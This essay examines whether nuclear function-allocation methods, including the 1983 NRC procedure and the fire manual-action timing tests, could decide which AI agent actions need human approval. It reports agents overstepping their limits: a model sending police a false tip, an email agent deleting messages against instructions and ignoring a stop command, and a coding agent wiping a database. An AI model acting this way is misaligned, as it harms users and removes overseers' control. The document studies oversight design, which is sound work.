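# Using nuclear function allocation to decide which AI decisions need human approval

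## The question and the terms it needs

Function allocation is the part of engineering design in which people decide whether a person, a machine or both together will perform each function. A function is a bounded piece of a system's work with its own product, such as keeping the water in a reactor at the right level, and designers define it before they decide who or what will perform it. Nuclear engineers have written procedures for these decisions. Whether the same procedures could settle which decisions of an AI system need a person's approval is an open question of some practical importance. Human oversight is the umbrella term for every arrangement by which people watch, approve, correct or stop an AI system. The EU AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and US policy on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate levels of human judgment, but both largely leave open which decisions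 a person has to make.

A small case from 2026 shows the difficulty. On July 18, in an automated test at the AI company Anthropic, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police, so the model submitted a tip claiming that it might have information about the case. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it among the spam in the website's records.

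Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions barred the model from buying anything, logging in to websites, opening accounts, giving out personal data or making destructive submissions. These instructions did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) classes the episode as a case of Claude submitting a sensitive form "when it should not have".

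Somebody had already tried to decide which actions were off limits, apparently by listing bad things an agent might do on the web. Adding form submissions to that list would also rule out using a search box, which is a form too, and the list would still have gaps elsewhere. Is there a systematic method for deciding which actions may go ahead and which must wait for a person's approval?

### What AI agents do now

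In that test Claude was working as an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions it takes itself, such as running software or sending payments. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 experienced agent users in July and August 2026 for *Babysitting AI Agents*. Of these, 84% used agents to build software features, 74% to search the web and gather information, and 55% for administrative tasks. People usually describe a task in a few words of ordinary language, such as "fix a piece of code", and leave the agent to work out the steps, choose among them and decide how to report back.

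The same researchers collected 6,623 instances of agents letting their users down, taken from Reddit posts. In 276 of them, an agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. In 81, users complained that the agent kept asking for permission when it should have continued working. These counts don't show how often either problem occurs, since people post about what angers or alarms them, and Mittal and colleagues found no correlation between the Reddit ranking and what their 73 users had experienced. Still, an agent that asked before every step would only replace the first complaint with the second.

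*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents behave when only the wording of an instruction holds them back. The study ran four models on 286 tasks, built from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, in a test environment that left the forbidden action technically possible. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model and the software around it. Giving the models more room to reason made almost no difference. The 19.2% figure is not an estimate for everyday use, because every task was based on a known way of going wrong. It does show that an agent's own judgment of its authority is a poor substitute for someone setting the limits beforehand.

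### Function allocation and the Fitts list

The study of how to make such decisions began in air traffic control. The psychologist Fitts (1951), in *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system*, an 84-page report that he edited with nine co-authors, was looking for "a general answer to the problem of dividing responsibility between men and machines". Part of the answer was a list of eleven abilities, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprinted in full. In slightly shortened form:

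| People appeared better at | Machines appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part when needed | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
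| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Fitts and his co-authors qualified their list, which taken literally is a rule to automate whatever the machine does better and give the rest to the person. They compared people only with "present-day machines" and added that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. Several entries in the left-hand column, including inductive reasoning, have since become doubtful or plainly out of date.

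Kovesdi (2022), in *Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation of Existing Nuclear Power Plants*, sums up three objections to the list that are more serious than its age. People and machines often share a function, so the two columns present a false choice. The right assignment depends on circumstances that a general list leaves out. And designers who automate everything they can will leave people whatever remains, whether or not it makes a job that a person can do well. Fitts wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make a list. De Winter and Dodou defend it on narrower ground, as a theory that explains fairly well which functions engineers have automated. That defence is reasonable, but decisions about AI agents need a guide to what people should automate, and a good account of what they have automated doesn't provide one.

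The list can still be accurate as a comparison of abilities in a setting close to its origins. In *Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025), 26 people shared a simulated surface-polishing task with a robot arm. The pair did less damage by polishing in the wrong place when the person steered the tool and the robot supplied the force than when the roles were reversed, as the list would predict.

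The police form is a harder case. The list assigns it to the machine because filling in forms is routine work. Deciding whether to send the tip takes judgment, which the list assigns to humans, but nearly everything people now ask agents to do takes judgment too, and the list gives no way to pick out the judgments that are worth a person's time. The reason for wanting somebody to look at the form before it was sent has little to do with whether people or machines fill in forms better.

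### Approval, supervision, stopping and review

The 1951 report also set out four possible roles for people in a future control system: no role, with fully automatic control; monitoring an automatic system; performing the critical functions in a semi-automatic system; and running the whole system, with machines gathering and displaying the data. Approving an AI system's action, as people now understand it, does not quite fit any of these roles, because the machine does all the work up to the last step and the person only consents.

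Later researchers have ranked such mixtures on scales of automation levels. For a single action, it is more useful to ask what happens if the person does nothing. An incident from February 2026 illustrates four different answers. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she asked for suggestions on what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

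That was human approval, often called having a human in the loop, where an action does not happen until a person agrees to it. If Yue does nothing, every message stays where it is. She has to read and judge the suggestions, so a bigger inbox takes more of her attention, though the agent will wait as long as she likes.

Yue's inbox was much bigger than the test inbox on which the arrangement had worked for weeks. The rule about waiting seems to have dropped out while the agent was compressing the mail into its working memory, and it started deleting. Without choosing to, Yue had moved to human supervision (human on the loop), where the action goes ahead unless a person who is watching stops it. A supervisor doesn't have to review each message, but she has to be looking at the right moment, notice that something is wrong and decide quickly.

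Yue did all of that, but when she told the agent to stop, it carried on. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. The power to stop a system is therefore separate from watching it. Stopping the agent takes less judgment, because she only needs to know that something is wrong and can work out later which deletions were mistakes. It depends much more on engineering, because the control has to be within reach and work whether or not the agent responds to commands. If nobody uses the control, the agent keeps running. Someone can also have this power without watching, like a technician who pulls a plug after a phone call.

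People need time to supervise or stop an action, and some actions leave none. In Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, Jeremy Crane, founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, said that a coding agent had deleted the company's working database and its backups with a single command to the cloud provider. People can only approve an action like that beforehand or review it afterwards.

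Review after the fact means going through what the agent did, undoing what can still be undone and changing the rules for next time. The reviewer is under no time pressure but needs a record of what happened, and the review's value depends on how much of the harm is reversible. If nobody does the review, the deletions stand. The Philadelphia tip received only this kind of review, and the police heard about it more than eleven weeks late.

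An agent can work under different arrangements for different actions. Participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, which the experimenters had sorted by whether they spent money, sent or published something, deleted something, or read private information. Five actions did none of these and ran automatically. Sorting actions by consequence is better than listing forbidden ones, but the sending category would have covered both the tip to the police and a routine reply to a colleague. The spending, sending and deleting categories each included actions that the day's goals required and actions that overstepped them, so the experimenters could not tell from the category alone which ones deserved a person's attention.

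### Why involve a person at all

Usually the first reason people give is that a person may catch the machine's errors. Zhang and colleagues found something consistent with this: agents that consulted their user before finishing a task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, against 21.6% for the others. (This is a correlation. Agents that ask may be more careful in other ways.)

Responsibility is a different reason to require human approval. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed only to suggest deletions but deleted a few promotional emails itself. Its user lost nothing of value, but they argue that something had still gone wrong, because the decision was hers to make. At work, she might also have to answer for it. Consent can also become outdated. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes agents that took permissions people had granted for one purpose and later applied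 them to decisions those people never made, which even an agent that was always right could do.

The arrangements described so far give no role to the person the decision affects. If a system refuses someone a loan, they may want to put their case to a person with the power to change the decision. Their claim to a hearing remains even if the system makes fewer errors, or if an employee who never hears from them clicks to approve the refusal.

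Lastly, people may need to stay able to take over. In 1951, Fitts and his co-authors urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor a complex automatic machine and step in when it broke down, since an air traffic controller who has not been following the traffic cannot suddenly make sensible decisions about it. They also expected pilots who relied on the autopilot to lose some of their skill at flying by hand.

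A method that compares how well people and machines perform is suited to the first of these reasons. It will remove the person once the machine makes fewer mistakes than the person checking it and the person no longer catches enough of them to justify the delay. The comparison doesn't address the other reasons, which can conflict with its result. For example, keeping a pilot in practice means giving the pilot landings that the autopilot would have flown better. An official who signs off five hundred recommendations in an afternoon may have accepted responsibility for all of them without catching any errors. Anyone who borrows a method from engineering therefore needs to know which reason it was designed for.

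### Why nuclear practice is a candidate

The nuclear industry has had strong reasons to take the problem seriously, because a badly assigned function can contribute to an accident and a regulator examines the design. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a written procedure for allocating control functions in 1983. Under its current review guidance, as Kovesdi describes it, the commission expects applicants to use a structured approach and to give a technical basis for each assignment to people or to automation. A company held to that standard for an AI agent would have to explain in writing why it was safe to let the agent submit web forms on its own, and someone outside the company would read the explanation.

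In *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992), an expert group convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency complained that plant designers often assigned functions to people or machines ad hoc, without enough thought about what people can and cannot do. The group proposed a systematic process instead, but concluded that no "single, fully deterministic solution" was possible and that some steps would always rest on judgment. It expected that as machines took over the work that could be fully prescribed, the operator would become a "situation manager" who deals with the unexpected.

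The practice may not transfer fully to AI agents. Engineers know a plant's functions before they build it, whereas people give AI agents open-ended tasks in vague language. Kovesdi adds that the nuclear guidance mostly assumes a new plant and concentrates on safety systems, with little on ordinary power production, and that very few worked examples of the 1983 procedure are public.

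## The 1983 nuclear procedure for dividing control between people and automation

In 1979 and 1980, a human-factors firm called Biotechnology, Inc. reviewed the histories of recent US military projects. Defense Department regulations already required designers to allocate functions, but the firm found no published case of anyone doing so systematically for a whole system. Designers had several models to choose from, but no generally accepted method, and they did not routinely use one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then sponsored the firm to write a procedure for nuclear control rooms, under the direction of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983) describes the procedure in enough detail for a design team to follow.

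Pulliam and colleagues divide the early design of a plant into 26 steps, and the procedure fills two of them. Before those two steps, engineers break the plant's work into functions, propose equipment for each one and estimate which control actions the equipment will need. A function's product can be a substance, such as steam, or information, such as a report to the electricity grid's operators. The boundaries between functions are partly a matter of convenience. Pulliam and colleagues accept that a team could divide the same plant in several ways, and they recommend whichever division helps most with the decisions.

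A small panel considers the functions one at a time. It includes design engineers and human-factors specialists, with experienced operators on hand, and an engineering psychologist normally chairs it. Each round may involve several hundred decisions, and there may be several rounds, so a first decision should take only a few minutes. If the panel can't agree, the chair decides. Someone records the choice, the alternatives and the reasons, because nobody can work out the reasons later from the finished plant.

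### Two estimates for each function

Pulliam and colleagues have the panel estimate, for each function, how well people would perform it and how well a machine would. They use two estimates because a single ranking of people against machines, of the kind the Fitts list encourages, doesn't show how good the better of the two is. For example, both can slowly sort objects by size well, and neither is very good at weighing many conflicting values.

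If human performance runs along the horizontal axis of a graph and machine performance up the vertical axis, every function becomes a point, and functions that suit both equally lie on the diagonal. Flying an aircraft in the early days of aviation would have been near the bottom-left corner, where neither does well. What the panel does next depends on where the point falls:

| People | Machine | Usual decision |
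|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Acceptable | Automate |
| Acceptable | Unacceptable | Give the function to a person |
| Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Redesign, or keep the function only as a last resort |
| Clearly better | Acceptable | Give it to a person unless something else overrides |
| Acceptable | Clearly better | Automate unless something else overrides |
| Acceptable | About as good | Decide on cost, workers' preferences or experience with proven designs |

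The graph has no numbers. Each axis combines many qualities that nobody knew how to measure on one scale, so Pulliam and colleagues declined to specify where "unacceptable" ends. Two competent panels could put the same function in different regions. The graph also covers only performance, and Pulliam and colleagues note that legal restrictions, cost or workers' preferences may take precedence over it.

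### Steps 1 to 4: what the panel settles before comparing

The panel first looks for mandatory allocations, which are assignments fixed by law, policy, safety or physical limits before anyone compares how well people and machines perform.

Step 1 is to decide whether automation is mandatory. It is if heat or radiation would make the place unsafe for people, if the function needs a speed or a kind of analysis beyond human ability, if a law or regulation requires automation, or if safety policy doesn't allow waiting for an operator. The procedure leaves borderline cases of human weakness for later. Step 2 is to check that engineers can build sufficiently reliable automation in time and at a reasonable cost.

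Step 3 is to decide whether a person is mandatory. A person is mandatory if a law, regulation or labor agreement requires one, or if no feasible automation exists. A person is also mandatory for policy-level and on/off control, which means deciding what the plant should produce, keeping it within legal safety standards, and starting and stopping it. In step 4, the human-factors specialists advise on whether a person could do what step 3 requires.

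If a person could not perform the function, the panel may not assign it to one anyway. Step 3 has already ruled out a machine, so Pulliam and colleagues say that the function "cannot be allocated" as it stands. The panel must send it back to the designers, who must split it into smaller functions, redefine it or find a different engineering solution. Splitting a function because nobody can allocate it as a whole is called repartition. The panel must also send a function back in step 2 if automation is mandatory but engineers can't build it.

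Suppose a regulation required an operator to confirm every movement of the ventilation dampers (the flaps that direct air through a building) during a radiation leak, but the movements came too quickly for anyone to judge. Showing the operator a confirmation button for each one would nominally satisfy the regulation but fail step 4. The designers might separate the decision to seal off the building, which an operator has time to make, from the individual movements that carry it out, though they would still need to check that this met the regulation. Or they might choose equipment that contained the leak long enough to give the operator time.

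This is the most demanding rule in the procedure, because when a function must be under human control, the designers have to make that control possible. The discussion of the graph allows a function that neither people nor machines perform acceptably to stay in the system as a last resort, an exception that Step 4 does not include.

The graph is not fully consistent with the four mandatory steps. Pulliam and colleagues place every function that requires a person in the region where machine performance is unacceptable. That is right when automation isn't feasible, but a labor agreement can require a person for something a machine does very well. It makes more sense to apply the four steps as a filter before using the graph.

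### Steps 5 to 14: comparing, splitting and giving work back

In step 5, the panel analyzes what the remaining control tasks would demand of a person, using eight headings: sensing, monitoring, processing information, interpreting, deciding, remembering, responding and controlling. To save time, it concentrates on the demands that might be too much for a person and on how many actions are needed in a given period. Engineers likewise estimate which parts would be hard to automate.

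In step 6, the panel can again split a function that is too large or has parts that need different treatment. It then automates the whole function if a machine would clearly do better (step 7), or assigns all of it to a person if a person would (step 8). Step 7 includes functions that automation performs only passably, as long as people would perform them worse.

Pulliam and colleagues expect a large proportion of functions to pass through both steps undecided, because people and machines should share them. In steps 9 and 10, the panel divides the mental tasks within each of these functions between the operator and the machine. The machine might watch for readings outside the normal range, display a recommended procedure, or keep an alarm on the screen until the operator cancels it, while the operator interprets the situation and decides what to do. Their example is the ventilation of the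 building that houses a reactor's auxiliary equipment. Thermostats run the fans and heating, and a program controls the dampers in normal operation. The operator must recognize abnormal conditions and, if radiation is leaking, rearrange the dampers to contain it.

After considering who can do the work, the panel also considers in steps 11 and 12 what happens to the operators' knowledge of the plant. Operators use a mental model, a working picture of how the plant behaves and what state it is in, to predict what an action will do and to diagnose faults. People who control a process keep this picture current without trying, but those who only watch a display learn more slowly, and their attention drifts.

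Pulliam and colleagues give the example of an automatic controller that maintains the water level in the pressurizer, the tank that keeps a reactor's cooling water under pressure. When a small leak begins, the controller replaces the lost water from the reserves, so the operator notices nothing until an alarm goes off. The operator first responds by calling for more water from the reserves, which are already empty. Both actions were reasonable given the information available.

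Cognitive support is the information and activity that keep an operator's understanding of an automated system current. Activity matters because an operator can ignore a display, however good. In step 11, the panel gives people some control tasks that either people or automation could do well. The crew is already, in the procedure's words, "present and paid for", and the work may keep them informed and satisfied and save the cost of automation. The tasks must not be demeaning or overload anyone. In step 12, the panel reviews the functions it has already automated and may return some to people if the operators would otherwise lose track of the plant.

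This approach differs from comparing performance. A panel can reasonably give a person a task that a machine would do better at the time, because the person will need the practice or the information later. In principle, it also rules out busywork, since confirming a message that requires no thought would do little for the person's mental model.

Step 13 is the last formal chance to repartition. In step 14, the panel settles anything left over based on cost, consistency with earlier designs, or the preferences of the crew, the management or the designer.

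### Steps 15 to 19: the part left to the other side

Very few functions end up entirely with a person or a machine. In step 15, the panel specifies what automatic support people need for each function it has given them. Among other things, it asks what happens if the operator fails to act, and whether automation could then keep the plant stable. Step 16 records the provisional assignment to a person.

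In step 17, the panel defines the residual human role for each automated function, meaning what people must still be able to see, decide and do. It checks whether the operator could diagnose a fault from the displays, and whether the controls would let someone intervene in an emergency or rearrange the equipment for maintenance. If not, the panel has to enlarge the human role before it provisionally assigns the function to automation in step 18. In step 19, it lists the automatic controls that engineers will have to develop.

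The operator may also need access at more than one level, for example to change the target for a whole system or to take over a single component if the higher-level control fails. Writing only "operator can override" in the design would leave most of these questions unanswered.

### Why policy-level control stays with people

Pulliam and colleagues look for the smallest possible human role by imagining a power plant that runs by itself for its entire working life, except that people start it and stop it. They then consider how an operator and an automatic system might share control of a less automated plant. If both can work the same controls, they may follow conflicting plans. Permanently dividing the controls between them prevents this conflict, but the operator then cannot change the level of production or step in when the automatic system breaks down.

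The 1983 procedure favors running the automatic system inside a wider control loop, in which the operator can see what the system is doing, override it and choose which functions it takes on. The system also needs to detect when the operator has acted, so that it doesn't work against the change.

Pulliam and colleagues argue that people should keep ultimate control because machines exist to do people's work, so people have to be able to direct them to that purpose. This is close to an axiom, and they offer little argument for it. It explains why on/off control is on their list of mandatory human functions regardless of whether people or machines would perform it better. It doesn't imply that somebody should consent to every valve movement, because people can set objectives for a machine and start, stop or override it while it makes thousands of decisions without their approval.

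Some safety systems are an awkward exception because they act automatically and leave the control-room operator only partly able to interfere. Pulliam and colleagues count these as human control too, exercised earlier by the people who designed the system or set the policy. This does identify who made the decision, but it is a generous use of the word "control", since those people are absent when the system acts and can't respond to anything they failed to foresee.

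### The six tests

During the 19 steps, the panel works quickly and accepts its best first guess. But in the second phase, an evaluation team rejects an allocation unless the team is reasonably certain it is good. There is usually no plant or simulator to experiment on at this stage, so the team reasons from the design documents and experience with similar plants.

In the first test, the team treats the operator as a component and checks whether a person can sense, decide and act as the function requires. It examines each function separately, as though one operator were handling all of it. If every function passes, the team adds up everything that would happen together in each state of the plant and compares the total with what the whole crew can do. Examining only single functions would miss the problem that ten tasks that are easy one at a time may be impossible if an emergency brings them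 all at once.

In the second test, the team considers the person more fully, including stress, shift length, heat, noise and relations with colleagues and supervisors. The third test covers cost, including the risk that designers assume an expensive training program, managers cut it first when money runs short, and the plant ends up with operators who can't do what the design assumed. The fourth test checks whether the planned crew, procedures, training and supervision would support the work given to people.

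The team then tests whether cognitive support is adequate and, finally, whether people would find the job satisfying over the long run. If any of the six tests fails, the function, or sometimes the whole design, goes back for changes. Pulliam and colleagues expected this to happen repeatedly before a design was finished.

### The trial at an imaginary plant

New reactor construction in the United States had effectively stopped by 1983, so the commission also wanted a way to find unsafe allocations in existing plants. For this, Pulliam and colleagues kept three of the six tests, the two on human performance and the one on cognitive support. They doubted that any utility would let them look for weaknesses in a working plant, so they created a fictional one, Grand Tower No. 2. They combined documents describing a real reactor's ventilation with other material and changed the reactor's details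 to protect its owners. Members of the design staff stood in for the operators.

Three human-factors analysts, with help from an engineer who knew the system, applied the three tests to five ventilation functions. They found no significant problem in eight of the fifteen combinations of test and function, and wrote notes on the other seven. In one note, they recommended automating the interpretation of alarms because so many alarms would distract operators during an emergency shutdown. The plant engineer objected that the number was normal for the industry and didn't confuse well-trained people, and the objection was recorded.

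The analysts also noted that operators had to telephone a colleague to learn whether a fault in an exhaust filter had been fixed, and thought a computer display should show this. But they thought operators probably had a poor understanding of how cooling and airflow worked, and recommended that people intervene more often during normal running. A simple rule to automate more, or to automate less, would have missed one of these problems.

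The trial shows what the tests produce, but it is weak evidence that they find real hazards, because the plant was imaginary and nobody had consulted operators. The analysts also had no standard for deciding when a poor allocation was unacceptable. Pulliam and colleagues say the procedure wasn't ready for regulatory use.

The researchers also tried to quantify "goodness of allocation". Judges rated the demand that each function placed on people from 0 (none) to 5 (close to human limits). The researchers left out the zeros and reversed the other ratings, so that a demand of 5 became a score of 1, then averaged the scores and converted them to percentages. To reflect safety, they multiplied each function's average by a weight for how serious its failure would be. The mean of these products was the plant's score.

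The researchers filled in arbitrary values for the three tests that the panel had not carried out. The weighting is also a problem, because a badly allocated function that scores 40 with a weight of 2 contributes 80, more than a well allocated function that scores 75 with a weight of 1. A high total could therefore mean that the plant has many critical functions rather than well allocated ones. Pulliam and colleagues found the scores generally consistent with the written notes, but both came from largely the same documents. They recommended using the scores only alongside written findings, which an engineer can at least use to see what to fix.

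### Expert judgment and its limits

Pulliam and colleagues call allocation "an intractable problem" that gets worse as systems become more complex, and say "there is no cookie cutter." Nobody can identify all the relevant variables, and many of the known ones are hard to measure. Most decisions also involve a conflict between values, such as safety and power production.

The shortage of data was especially bad for mental work. Researchers had measured visible tasks such as typing or steering a vehicle, but Pulliam and colleagues found almost no data on comparing readings, predicting what a plant will do or planning a response, which make up most of a control-room operator's work. Earlier allocation methods had failed partly because they assumed that such data existed. The procedure therefore relied mainly on the panel's expert judgment, informed by what people remembered or had recorded about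 similar plants.

The 19 steps set the order of the questions and make it harder to forget one, but the answers at most steps are still opinions, so the procedure can look more objective than it is. A panel with no experience of a comparable system would struggle, since Pulliam and colleagues regard that experience as the main basis for judgment.

They still argue that the procedure would "certainly" improve control rooms, because the industry had neglected the question and any systematic approach would help. This is plausible, since they estimated that human error caused about half of the accidents that released radiation, while designers spent less than a tenth of their effort on the human role. But they never compared a team that used the procedure with one that didn't, and their first recommendation for further work was to try it in a real design. They also thought it would suit traffic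 routing and intelligence analysis with minor additions, but they didn't test that either.

### Is function allocation a real method?

Robert Fuld, who had worked on nuclear control rooms, called function allocation a "fiction" in articles published in 1993 and 2000. He thought it was a useful theory but not a practical design method, because engineers mostly adapt earlier designs and inherit the division of work between people and machines with the equipment. On this view, a document that presents the allocation as a separate decision may describe a choice that nobody made.

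The 1983 report offers some support for him. Pulliam and colleagues say that designers invent by adapting existing technology, and that choosing equipment, allocating functions and planning the crew can seem to happen all at once. In the ventilation trial, they had hoped to find functions that cut across the plant's separate systems, but the functions they identified closely followed the engineers' existing breakdown of the equipment. Engineers can still examine decisions inherited from an older plant, and the procedure could be useful for checking them even if it poorly describes how people make them.

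Sidney Dekker and David Woods made a different objection in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002). (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argued that replacing a person with automation in one part of a task changes the rest of the task too, creating new work and new kinds of mistake, often ones that designers didn't expect. They wanted designers to start by asking how people and automation can work together, rather than by deciding who does what.

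This is a strong objection to the graph, which treats human and machine performance as two properties of a function that already exists. It is less damaging to the whole procedure, because Pulliam and colleagues also expected automation to create new tasks and errors, and much of steps 11, 12, 15 and 17 is about coordination. But the panel has to foresee those changes from documents. If Dekker and Woods are right about surprises, some of the most important failures will appear only after people start using the system.

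De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list partly because it is simple, plausible and widely applicable. Their defence gives some support to making the two estimates, but it doesn't show that a panel following the 19 steps will produce a safer plant than a good design team working without them. Fuld's doubt on that point remains reasonable.

### Later versions

The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) 1992 method kept the cycle of proposing assignments and then evaluating them, but had a broader scope that included maintenance, refuelling and testing. Pulliam and colleagues had left out maintenance, which they thought needed a separate approach. The agency's expert group also wanted plant managers to take part in the evaluation and settle the job descriptions of key operating staff. It added a final audit and a way to use experience from the running plant in later decisions, which partly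 addresses the problem of surprises.

The IAEA group was more cautious than the 1983 procedure about relying on people when automation fails. Where possible, it wanted automatic systems to fail gradually and to be reliable enough that operators would not have to step in. Otherwise, operators could suddenly have to perform a task they had hardly ever practiced. The group also recommended adding automation in planned stages, each building on the success of the one before. Both recommendations improve on the 1983 procedure, in which a panel could specify a sensible emergency role for an operator who would be out of practice by the time it was needed.

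The 1983 procedure is still used as a reference. The US power industry's guidance on control rooms follows it closely, and Idaho National Laboratory (2024) lists it among the existing guidance in a report on a newer allocation method. US nuclear researchers returned to it in 2025 and 2026 reviews that aim to update the technical basis for allocation. They emphasize that the best assignment depends on a system's goals, safety requirements and operating circumstances, so designers need to revisit it. Pulliam and colleagues had already said that allocation should continue throughout a system's life, although most of their procedure covers the period before the system is built.

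## How nuclear regulators test whether a human action can be relied on

When designers allocate a task to an operator, they are predicting that the operator can do it. If they allow ten minutes to open a valve after an alarm, for example, they are predicting that somebody will notice the alarm, understand it and reach the valve in time. The evaluation team in the 1983 procedure checked such predictions mostly by reasoning from documents. Regulators in the United States and Britain now ask for a timed analysis of the operator actions that matter most to safety, and for trials in which operators perform the tasks.

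### What an applicant must document

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), usually called NUREG-0711, describes what the commission's staff look for when a company applies to build or change a plant. Function allocation is part of one of the review's 12 elements and comes before task analysis, staffing, the design of displays and controls, and testing. The applicant breaks down the plant's overall goals of protecting the public and generating power into functions, then assigns each function a level of automation.

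The levels of automation run from manual control to fully automatic operation. Between them are shared operation, "operation by consent" and "operation by exception". In operation by consent, automation takes over a function when people direct it to. In operation by exception, it runs alone except in situations that designers have defined in advance. Operation by consent resembles human approval, but an operator may consent once to a whole function and then watch it run.

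The applicant must explain its method, list the final allocations and give a technical basis for each one. It must also describe the role left to humans and, as in the 1983 tests, consider the whole job as well as each task.

The process requires a lot of paperwork, but the standard for each reason is fairly low. The NRC accepts any one of several factors as a technical basis, including existing practice, cost and experience with earlier plants. An applicant could keep an assignment mainly because the previous plant had it, which is roughly what Fuld said engineers do.

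The NRC examines a smaller set of important human actions more closely. Applicants identify these actions from both their risk calculations and the standard accident analyses that every plant must submit. A credited human action is an operator action that a nuclear safety analysis relies on to prevent or limit an accident. The NRC treats every credited action as important, even if it has little effect on the calculated risk. For each one, the applicant must show how the task analysis, controls, procedures and training make the action achievable.

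### Time available and time required

For an important action, the applicant compares the time available with the time required. Engineers calculate the time available from how the plant would behave in the accident. The time required is how long people need to notice the problem, work out what it is, decide what to do and do it.

The NRC wants the estimate of how long an action takes to come from a written sequence of steps, including mental steps as well as physical ones, such as turning valves. The sequence may use only alarms, displays and controls that would still work in the accident being analyzed. If the action needs more people than the normal crew, the estimate also includes the time to call them in. The applicant then adds a margin and justifies it, but NUREG-0711 does not specify how large it should be.

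The NRC worked out the test in most detail for fires. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant damaged cables serving duplicate sets of safety equipment, and the commission later required plants to keep such duplicates apart, for example with a barrier that could withstand fire for three hours. In the early 1990s it emerged that Thermo-Lag, a widely used barrier material, didn't last as long as it should. Some plants planned, without the commission's approval, to send operators to work the equipment by hand during a fire instead of replacing the material or moving the equipment. When the NRC objected in 2002, an industry representative replied that the practice was widespread.

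The commission therefore had to decide when it could accept a human action in place of a fire barrier. It started writing a rule, abandoned it, and published the criteria as guidance for its reviewers. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions in Response to Fire* (NUREG-1852, 2007) distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action that a crew completes in time once in three attempts is feasible, but it is reliable only if different crews can repeat it with a high success rate under varying conditions.

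Engineers start the clock at the first sign of fire. They call the moment when operators have finished the action and checked its effect T2, and the moment when it would be too late T3. The action is feasible if T2 comes before T3. To count as reliable, it must also pass this test:

T2 + margin ≤ T3

Suppose a fire could close a valve that supplies cooling water, and engineers calculate that operators have 40 minutes from the first alarm to reopen it by hand. A crew practices the job while someone times it:

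| Stage | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Confirm the fire and find out where it is | 4 |
| Choose the procedure and brief an operator | 3 |
| Collect a radio, keys and tools | 2 |
| Walk to the valve | 6 |
| Open it by hand | 5 |
| Check the flow and report back | 2 |
| **Total (T2)** | **22** |

The action is feasible, with 18 minutes to spare. But the crew practiced in clean air, on a clear route, with a valve that turned easily. The engineers might add 6 minutes for wearing breathing apparatus, 4 for a detour around fire hoses, 3 for a stiff handwheel and 4 for a slower crew. This margin of 17 minutes brings the total to 39, so the action passes by one minute. If they doubled the drill time instead, the total would be 44 minutes and the action would fail.

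Doubling has some support. In 2004 the NRC gathered six experts in plant operation, fire and human factors to suggest a margin for a rule it was writing, and their work pointed to a factor of two. The experts had looked for measurements to base the margin on but found none they could use directly. The NRC published the exercise as an illustration and told analysts that they need not always show a factor of two. In a case as close as the valve, the result depends on which margin is used.

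The drill removes a larger source of error, which is the estimate of how long a job will take. The panel knew of extreme cases in which planners expected a complicated job to take 30 minutes, but a fairly realistic demonstration took nearly 90. An applicant who had only estimated the time for the valve might have been wrong by more than any of these margins.

The NRC also has conditions that a plant must meet however much spare time the crew has. If smoke could seriously affect visibility, the plant should generally not count on the action. The person assigned to the valve can't also be fighting the fire. The job needs a written procedure and trained staff, and crews must repeat the more complex demonstrations periodically, partly to check that the route is still clear. *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, a US plant's 98-page evaluation of its own actions against these criteria,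 includes photographs of the equipment and plans of the fire areas.

When an action fails the test, the plant can keep tools beside the valve, choose another route or divide the work among more people, and then repeat the test. If the action still fails, the plant has to protect the equipment some other way. This is the 1983 rule about functions that "cannot be allocated", with a timed test added.

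### The 30-minute convention

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) prefers not to rely on human action in accidents that develop quickly. Under one of the Safety Assessment Principles its inspectors apply, safety systems should start automatically in fast faults, "typically less than 30 minutes", and "no human intervention should then be necessary". ONR's *Allocation of Function Between Human and Engineered Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, reproduces this principle. By convention, a safety case therefore doesn't rely on operators to save the plant during the first half hour.

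Operators may still act sooner, and the convention only means that the plant must be safe if they don't. ONR mentions people shutting down a reactor by hand rather than leaving it to the automatic protection.

ONR allows a safety case to claim an operator action taken after 30 minutes only if the operators have enough time, adequate information to diagnose the fault, and suitable training. An existing plant must also have a written procedure that people can be expected to follow.

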